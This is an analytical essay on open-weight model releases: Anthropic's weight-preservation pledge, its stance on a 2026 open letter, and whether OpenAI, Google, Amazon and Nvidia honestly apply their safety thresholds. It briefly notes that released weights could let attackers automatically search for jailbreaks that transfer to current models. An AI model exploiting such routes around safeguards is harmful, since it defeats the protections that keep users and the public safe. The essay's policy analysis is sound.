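In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, but does not promise to publish them. Anthropic says preserving the weights avoids "irreversibly closing any doors" and would let it offer past models again.

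Anthropic has so far kept one model available after retiring it. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made the exception partly because the model was popular. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for later models, because hosting costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers.

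Publishing the weights would avoid that cost, since other people would pay for the computing. It would also address two of the drawbacks of retiring models that Anthropic lists: users lose models they value, and researchers can no longer study them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise but headed one section "Releasing The Weights Is Not A Viable Option". He suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to keep the weights if the company closes, until they are safe to release. Releasing a given model's weights adds less risk over time, as better open models appear and defences improve.

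### The open letter

The argument over Anthropic's position began with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in July 2026. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). By then, US officials were considering sanctions against Chinese labs, and reports suggested they might stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

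On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* counts 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, and the list grew to about 270 names, including Amazon, IBM, Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

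Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, increase competition and protect customers from depending on one supplier. They ask the government to expand access to computing and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

They also make a safety argument. They concede that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

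The Next Web reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. The open model GLM-5.2 analysed it instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. A hosted model's refusals can therefore hinder defenders, though a closed developer could also fix this by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its cyber models without handing over the weights.

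The signatories do not propose any level of capability above which a developer should withhold weights. OpenAI and Google both have safety frameworks with such levels, so the letter they signed is less cautious than their own policies. The letter also calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That works for a hosted product, which its developer can change after the first incident, but if a model can help someone start a pandemic, its developer cannot wait for demonstrated harm before deciding whether to publish it.

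### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's response on 27 July. His argument runs as follows:

1. Open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. They cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them, and they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.
2. Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are rarely "legitimate US businesses".
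3. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Whether it publishes the weights is irrelevant, since the most dangerous model may be one that it trains in secret for its army.
4. His second fear is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Open weights may carry a higher risk here because it is hard to add guardrails or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights.
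5. Governments should therefore restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter's economic case, but he rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

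In his biology example, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, to argue that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

The signatories' main example of defence is cybersecurity, where a company can release a fix in days. Even there, attackers can sometimes move faster, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Defence takes much longer in biology because someone has to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug, and a better model speeds up only part of that work.

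But an attacker also has to do physical work, and the laboratory trial with novices found no significant uplift from mid-2025 models on its main outcome. Amodei's argument is therefore about what more capable models may do. It is a good reason to test a frontier model before publishing it, and he agrees that tests should settle the question, but it gives little reason to withhold a model that is clearly too weak to help an attacker.

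### Whether mandatory tests amount to a ban

Some critics don't accept that Anthropic opposes a ban. Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, drafted in late July and published in September, that the company's proposals amount to one. Masnick makes a similar charge in his full headline, that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reads Anthropic's position as narrower than a ban.

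Mishcon de Reya is right about the wording. Amodei points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. He also says tests should determine whether the risks of open models can be reduced, and mentions modular training as one promising method.

The critics are closer to the truth about the effect on the best open models. If a government found that an open model and a closed one could both help a novice make a biological weapon, the closed model's developer could add safeguards and release it anyway. Few safeguards would last in the open model, so the test would limit how capable open models can be.

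OpenAI's High threshold already has this effect on its releases, but a legal requirement would extend it to every developer. Amodei does not say how capable a model would have to be before it needed testing, or what should happen to one that fails. Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator like the FAA, the US aviation authority, to screen advanced models before release, which suggests that some models would not be approved.

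### What Anthropic's policy implies about old models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, has no rule about publishing weights. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, mainly covers protecting weights from theft once a model reaches a threshold. The lowest biological and chemical threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises protections it calls ASL-3, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft.

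Publishing the weights of such a model would defeat the purpose of those protections by giving everyone an unguarded model at once. In a 2025 update, Anthropic said its main concern at this level was many people having access to unguarded models, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft.

Anthropic's policy gives no reason to keep the weights of below-threshold models secret. When Anthropic updated its security rules in October 2024, it wrote that models stored under ASL-2, its lower level of protection, "have not yet reached potentially harmful Capability Thresholds". The argument for releasing a retired Claude applies best to Claude 2 and the Claude 3 models, which had all come out by that October, because Anthropic protects some later models under ASL-3.

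When Anthropic made that judgement, it admitted that some of the tests behind it had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the models' capabilities was low. It was also assessing models that it would continue to host. Before publishing a model's weights, it would need to test what an attacker could do by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

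Such a test would probably be reassuring, because Claude 2 dates from 2023 and anyone who wants a capable model without safeguards can now download a much better one. Anthropic also accepts this kind of reasoning in principle. Since February 2026, its policy has allowed it to justify going ahead partly on marginal risk if it analyses its competitors' models. Where the argument plays a major role, it also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

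### Possible reasons for keeping an old Claude private

Amodei does not discuss releasing an old Claude in his post, and Anthropic does not explain in its policy or its preservation commitments why it has not released one. The table separates what the company has said from what others can only infer.

| Possible reason | What Anthropic has said | Status as a reason for withholding old models |
|---|---|---|
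| Nobody can monitor or withdraw the weights | Open models may pose a higher risk for this reason | Stated about open models in general |
| Commercial value | Protecting its business from competition has never been its goal | Inferred, mainly by critics |
| Distillation | Governments should deter large-scale distillation of American models | Inferred |
| Secrecy of designs and methods | It treats model architecture, size and cost as confidential | Inferred |
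| Setting a precedent | Nothing | Inferred |
| Doubt about its own tests | Some 2024 tests had gaps, and ruling out one threshold has become harder | Inferred |
| The welfare of the models | Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally | Inferred |

Loss of control is a real drawback of any open release. Someone could use an uncensored Claude 3 for fraud or harassment, and Anthropic could not stop them. But people can already do this with many better models, so loss of control does little to explain Anthropic's decision unless the company also wants to avoid having its name attached to the result. Google's name was attached to Gemma's output when the model invented allegations about a senator.

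The commercial explanation is weaker for older models. Anthropic earns little or nothing from most retired models, and few customers would give up a current Claude for a free copy of Claude 2. A more recent model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, might still compete with the cheaper models Anthropic sells.

Distillation is not a good reason to withhold the earliest models. Publishing their weights would make it easier, because the developer could not limit requests or close accounts, but few labs would want to train a new model on the outputs of such an old one. Anthropic seems to have considered this risk manageable even in 2024, when it dropped a commitment to protect models under ASL-2 from distillation and said the concern remained for more capable ones.

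Secrecy is a more convincing reason for Anthropic to publish no weights. Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture and size, and Anthropic does not let even the outside reviewers of its risk reports disclose those details. If newer Claude models share parts of an old model's design, competitors could learn about them from its weights. An attacker could also use the weights to search automatically for jailbreaks and then try them on current models. That would be a legitimate safety reason to keep even a harmless model private, but Anthropic has not given it.

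Releasing one model's weights could also set an awkward precedent. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude 2, people would ask for those of Claude 3 next, and each refusal would look like an admission that the next model was dangerous or valuable. A clear written threshold would make those refusals easier to explain.

Doubt about safety testing is a better reason for withholding new models than old ones. In February 2026, Anthropic said of Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Opus 4.6 is far more capable than any model Anthropic sold in 2023.

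The welfare explanation is the most speculative. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it does not commit to acting on them. If it published a model's weights, it could not protect the model from people who retrained it. Apart from any concern about weapons, Anthropic might hesitate to publish weights for this reason if it takes seriously the possibility that models have welfare.

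Secrecy, commercial caution and the lack of an obvious benefit to the company probably explain Anthropic's decision better than the danger of its old models does. Most of these reasons would matter less if Anthropic trained a small model for release, using a design it was willing to reveal. OpenAI and Google have both done something like this. If training took no more computing than thezvi estimated for gpt-oss-120b, it would cost very little for a company valued at $965 billion in May, though staff time and safety testing would add to the cost.

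None of this makes Amodei's position contradictory. A company can think something is good for the public without having to provide it, just as it can support open-source software while selling proprietary software. But Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that below-threshold releases are unsafe, because the company has never given that as its reason.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic's critics think it withholds its weights mainly for money. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote that the company would not stop "until they kneecap open source". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found Anthropic's absence from the letter more interesting than the names on it. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which signed the letter, also criticised Anthropic's stance (Revell,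 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*).

Anthropic does have commercial incentives, because it sells access to closed models and cheap open ones can take its customers. All three of Amodei's proposals could slow its competitors, especially Chinese ones. Anthropic may also have a direct commercial grievance, since the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The evidence for the distillation is disputed. Masnick reports that several people he spoke to doubted there had been enough time, because Fable 5 had been out only briefly, and SiliconANGLE found no evidence that K3 had been trained using Mythos, Anthropic's other leading model. Critics also point out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which makes it awkward for the company to object to unauthorised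 copying.

Amodei's best reply is that he opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, the measure that would help his company most directly. He acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. The testing he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's own models. As The Next Web notes, he has argued for years that developers lose control of a frontier model once they publish its weights.

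A harder criticism is that Anthropic's position is inconsistent. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off worldwide because it had no practical way to apply a nationality rule. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, saying that the capability that prompted it was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Defenders of open weights make much the same marginal-risk argument when they say that restricting one model achieves little while others remain available.

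The Next Web offers a defence Anthropic could use: the company wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, which is different from giving away one that anybody can copy and alter. That difference justifies treating a hosted Fable 5 differently from a downloadable one. It is a much weaker reason for keeping Claude 2 private, because more capable models can already be downloaded.

The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI and Google still earn most of their money from closed models, and signed only after people had noticed they were missing. Motives therefore can't show whether a particular model is safe to publish. Anthropic could answer part of the charge by stating which of its old models it considers safe enough to release and why it still withholds them, or by releasing one.

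## Working conditional openness or self-validation: the arguments

Critics accuse Anthropic of withholding its weights for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Google face accusations of self-validation, which means publishing weights when it suits their business and using their own safety frameworks to approve the decision. The alternative view is that the frameworks set a real condition for release, and that the companies released gpt-oss and Gemma because the models met it.

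OpenAI ran a demanding test that gpt-oss could have failed, although outsiders can't tell whether the company would have acted on a failure. Google has published so little about Gemma 4's dangerous capabilities that outsiders can hardly assess its testing.

### The case that the condition is real

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to test gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities. It still stated a condition for release, trained the model as a well-funded attacker might, asked outsiders to criticise the method, and published the results, including those on which gpt-oss beat human experts. heise online reported that the company was also making evaluation code, prompts and guidelines public. If OpenAI had only wanted to justify a decision it had already made, it could have reported refusal rates, as earlier developers had, and few people would have complained.

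Wallace and colleagues, the staff who ran the test, defend it as a method that other developers can copy. But they also warn that developers will probably need new ways to keep open releases safe as models improve, such as preventing people from tuning a model for certain tasks. They would have had little reason to write that if they only wanted permission to keep publishing.

Outside supporters such as Zvi Mowshowitz and Ryan Greenblatt were more guarded. Both supported OpenAI's approach more than its claim that the model was below the High threshold.

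### The case that the labs approve themselves

OpenAI defined the High threshold, chose most of the tests, trained the attacker's version of the model, judged the scores and gained from the release. Aircraft manufacturers also do much of their own testing, but a regulator decides whether the aircraft may carry passengers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison systematically, scoring 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It argues that people may expect AI companies to offer as much assurance as those industries do, particularly now that legislation refers to the frameworks.

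Self-validation can happen without anyone lying. Staff who hope to release a model have to decide which expert baseline to use, when to stop training the attacker's version and whether a three-point lead is noise. Each decision can be reasonable even if they all favor release. OpenAI's biology verdict was vulnerable to this because the same scores could support either conclusion, depending on which baselines counted most.

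Few people make the whole charge, but some have made part of it. Özcan and colleagues complained about unverifiable frameworks, Steven Adler about a dropped promise on testing, and METR about undisclosed thresholds.

Some advocates of open models worry instead that governments will turn the labs' concerns into restrictions on everyone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. Someone with this worry might not mind OpenAI applying a strict threshold to its own releases, but would object if it became law.

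### What would tell the two apart

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how a lab behaves:

| Evidence | If the condition is real | If the labs approve themselves | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases stopped or changed by an assessment | Some, eventually | None, or only delays | One delay at OpenAI and no known cancellation |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Yes, and preferably public | Vague, private or adjusted | OpenAI's definition is public, but its score thresholds are private |
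| Tests that could make the model look more dangerous | The lab adds them | The lab avoids them | OpenAI added some, while Google published fewer over time |
| Outsiders who can say no | Possible but not necessary | None | None |

OpenAI does best on the third row, where Google's record points the other way. The other rows need more explanation.

### What changed during the July delay

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025, and only the second delay was about safety. The company had planned to release the model by the end of June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the research team had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*.

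On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, Altman announced another delay, this time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*), and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led the research on the model, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). He meant that OpenAI could not retire the model later, the way it retires hosted models. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

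OpenAI does not seem to have explained what it did in those weeks. Wallace and colleagues do not mention the delay, but they cite an OpenAI document published on 17 July and a web page they consulted on 1 August, so they were still working on the text after the announcement. They also tested Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out too late for SecureBio to include.

Another possible explanation for the delay is that OpenAI was acting on its outside reviewers' advice, for example by adding the protocol-debugging test. OpenAI had told the reviewers to suggest only changes it could make within 14 business days, which is close to the length of the delay. The explanation is a guess, because the public accounts don't date the individual changes.

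No published account describes OpenAI retraining gpt-oss or removing knowledge from it because of a test result, so OpenAI probably used the delay to improve the evidence, which is still worth something. Postponing an announced launch at a week's notice is embarrassing, and Moonshot released a strong competing model that same month. The delay is therefore modest evidence that safety work could hold up a release at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that a bad result could have stopped one.

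### Why the lack of cancellations proves little

No lab seems to have publicly cancelled an open release because the model reached a threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI's nearest precedent is GPT-2. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, citing possible misuse, and released the full model that November. But OpenAI staged that release out of general concern, years before it had a framework with thresholds.

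Moonshot came closer when it cut cyber material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, clearly changing an open model because of what it might do. However, it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability, which depends on how good other models are, rather than to stay below a fixed threshold.

If a lab cancelled a release, outsiders might never hear about it. A careful lab would also avoid most cancellations by choosing models it expected to pass. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High when it tested gpt-oss, a somewhat weaker model, and Google has kept Gemma well behind its best Gemini models. Both companies could therefore expect a pass before testing began.

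Suppose a conscientious lab chooses its open models so well that each has a 90% chance of passing its safety assessment. The chance that five in a row pass is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A lab that approves everything would also have five passes. Even five releases in a row would therefore do little to distinguish the two labs, and OpenAI has made only one general-purpose open release under its current framework.

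The apparent lack of a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss may be more informative. Competition from open models has grown a great deal since August 2025, but a successor good enough to compete with Kimi K3 could well reach the High threshold for cyber capability. If OpenAI has held back such a model for this reason, it is giving up some competitive advantage to keep to its threshold, and saying so would be the best evidence it could offer that the threshold limits what it releases. It may instead have decided that open models are not worth the money or the staff time.

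### Thresholds in advance and outsiders with a veto

The timing looks slightly suspicious, because OpenAI rewrote the threshold when it was already planning a release that would depend on it. Altman announced the open model in March 2025, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which contains the current definition of High, is dated 15 April.

There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the definition to suit gpt-oss. The framework covers all of OpenAI's models, and its biology definition compares a model with the tools of 2021. Comparing it with the tools of 2025 would have made an open model easier to approve. The definition was also public for almost four months before the release. The weakness is that OpenAI doesn't disclose the scores it uses to apply the definition.

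Google's thresholds were also public before Gemma 4 came out. This is less reassuring, because its framework doesn't clearly require Google to assess Gemma against them, and thresholds can only constrain a release if someone has to apply them.

No outsider could have stopped the release of gpt-oss or Gemma 4. This is consistent with the charge of self-validation but doesn't prove it, because a company can apply its own rule honestly without outside oversight. The lack of an outside veto matters more when a model is close to the threshold. If an outsider had disagreed with a close call on gpt-oss, they could have objected, but OpenAI could still have published the weights the same day.

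### What OpenAI stood to gain

An email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 shows that the company had considered open releases as a way to compete. Willison (2026) quotes it from the documents in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman proposed releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as the two-year-old GPT-3. He wanted to do this before Stability, a start-up known for its open image models, or anyone else did. He wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to find funding.

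If OpenAI gives away a model that is good enough for many purposes, a start-up can no longer charge much for a similar one, and investors have less reason to back it. OpenAI loses little because its paying customers want something better. It never carried out the 2022 plan, since it released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss. But gpt-oss was much like the model it had planned, useful but weaker than the best ones it sold.

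The remark about funding makes it hard to believe that safety is the main reason for discouraging similar releases. That part could still be read as a safety argument, since fewer developers would then be publishing powerful weights.

By January 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from China, where DeepSeek had just released R1, an open reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention. Asked on Reddit whether OpenAI would publish weights, Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy (Willison reproduces the answer). He added, in a part of the remark people usually leave out, that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority. It is unclear whether the disagreement was about safety, money or something else.

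When gpt-oss came out, Altman presented it as part of an American "open AI stack" based on democratic values. Goldman called the release a strategic response to open-source competition. She also cited Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who observed that OpenAI had built the models using only publicly known components. This let the company release useful models without revealing the designs behind its best products. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told her this was the best a company could do when it wanted both to help the public and to protect its business.

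OpenAI's choice of comparisons also fits its interests. According to Goldman, the company declined to benchmark gpt-oss against Chinese open models at launch, which could have made its model look less impressive. It did compare gpt-oss with them in biology, where their strength made the release look less risky. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since a safety comparison needs the best available alternatives and a product launch doesn't, but it is the kind of bias that critics of self-assessment worry about.

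In July 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, Axios reported. A spokesperson said that progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness", and that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. The spokesperson wanted the framework to let the US evaluate new models quickly and get the best tools to people defending computer systems. OpenAI had not explained how this would work for open weights. That same month, it signed the open letter against premature restrictions on them.

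These positions are consistent with a belief in conditional openness, under which OpenAI would support publishing weaker models and warn about stronger ones. They are equally consistent with self-interest, because rules that restrict only the most powerful open models would not restrict gpt-oss but would hinder companies whose open models compete with OpenAI's paid products.

OpenAI's safety threshold and commercial interests have mostly favoured the same policy so far, which is to give away a second-tier model and keep the best ones closed. This makes it hard to infer from OpenAI's behaviour which of them determines what it releases. A model that OpenAI badly wanted to publish for commercial reasons, but rated as High in its own tests, would provide better evidence.

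### Why a motive does not refute a test

Whether gpt-oss can debug a laboratory protocol doesn't depend on whether OpenAI hoped to help researchers or to take customers from DeepSeek, and a fair test would give the same result either way. Academic scientists also want particular results, and their readers handle this by checking the method and repeating the experiment.

A motive does affect how much to trust the parts that nobody can check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any test there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. How reassuring a pass should be depends on how often the tester lets dangerous models through:

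| Tester | Safe models passed | Dangerous models passed | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and neutral | 90% | 20% | 9% |
| Careful but keen to release | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 30% |

For the keen tester, the last figure is (0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1), or about 18%. A pass from this tester is weaker evidence than one from a neutral tester, but it is still useful. The motive makes the test worthless only if it leads the company to approve everything, and OpenAI published results that made gpt-oss look dangerous, which is some evidence against that.

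The motive matters least in cybersecurity, where CAISI's independent tests support OpenAI's finding, and most in biology, where the verdict depended on private thresholds and outsiders have published almost no tests.

OpenAI also has a selfish reason to test honestly for catastrophic harm, because it would face lawsuits, new regulation and lasting damage to its reputation if someone used gpt-oss in a serious attack. This incentive is weakened, however, because such an attack might happen years later and be hard to trace to one model, while the benefits of a release come immediately.

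### Whether Amazon and Nvidia follow the practice

Other large American companies now publish capable open models and have their own safety frameworks, so they are a good test of whether below-threshold assessments are becoming normal. Meta said Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its framework. Amazon's and Nvidia's practices are less clear.

Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office work, on 1 December. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, and provides for evaluations before deployment. Amazon has already published framework assessments of some closed models in its Nova family, so it presumably tested Ergo too.

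It is unclear whether Amazon has published a threshold finding for Ergo. The benchmarks it promoted at launch cover coding, science and professional work. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes the model's speed, price and licence without mentioning a safety assessment. The model's documentation may contain a finding, but Amazon evidently did not make it central to the launch.

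Such a finding would matter more for Ergo than it did for gpt-oss. These are Amazon's scores for Ergo and three other models:

| Model | Amazon's private coding test | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo (open) | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 58.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 55.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 85.3% | 65.2% |

Neither is a hacking test, but programming and hacking take many of the same skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs at a broadly similar level to Ergo here, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Someone could therefore reasonably suspect that Ergo is near a cyber threshold. Only a cyber evaluation could settle the question, preferably one run after training the model further, as an attacker might.

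Amazon could say that Ergo adds little risk while Kimi is available. It also has a commercial reason to release the model. The Rundown AI notes that Amazon's cloud business could gain customers who want Ergo hosted on its hardware. The licence protects that business by requiring a separate agreement from any company that offers Ergo as a hosted service and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Otherwise, people may run, modify and share Ergo for free under an acceptable use policy. Some of the licence's most specific terms, like some of Llama's, are about competitors.

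Nvidia shows how a framework can fall behind a company's products. In a risk assessment from March 2025 or earlier, Nvidia wrote that it was not developing frontier models but could apply its existing framework to its advanced ones. On 4 June 2026, it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter open model that Nvidia (2026) describes as "frontier-scale". It is unclear whether the company has updated its position or assessed this model against a dangerous capability threshold.

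The safety information for a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, covers more familiar problems. Nvidia says it scanned training data for illegal and harmful content, partly with a filter built on Google's Gemma 3. That is a good use of an open model, but removing abusive images and text doesn't show whether Nemotron could help someone attack a network.

The missing finding is probably less urgent at Nvidia than at Amazon. In Amazon's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1% on the private coding test and zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Amazon had an interest in making a competitor look weak and may not have used the best settings, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Nvidia also publishes training data and methods, so outsiders can search the data for hazardous material. OpenAI and Google don't make this possible for gpt-oss or Gemma.

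Companies are adopting the language of thresholds faster than they are adopting OpenAI's testing method, malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues hoped the method would guide other open releases, but it does not seem to have become standard practice. It is expensive and needs specialists, and a company that skips it can still truthfully say that it has a safety framework.
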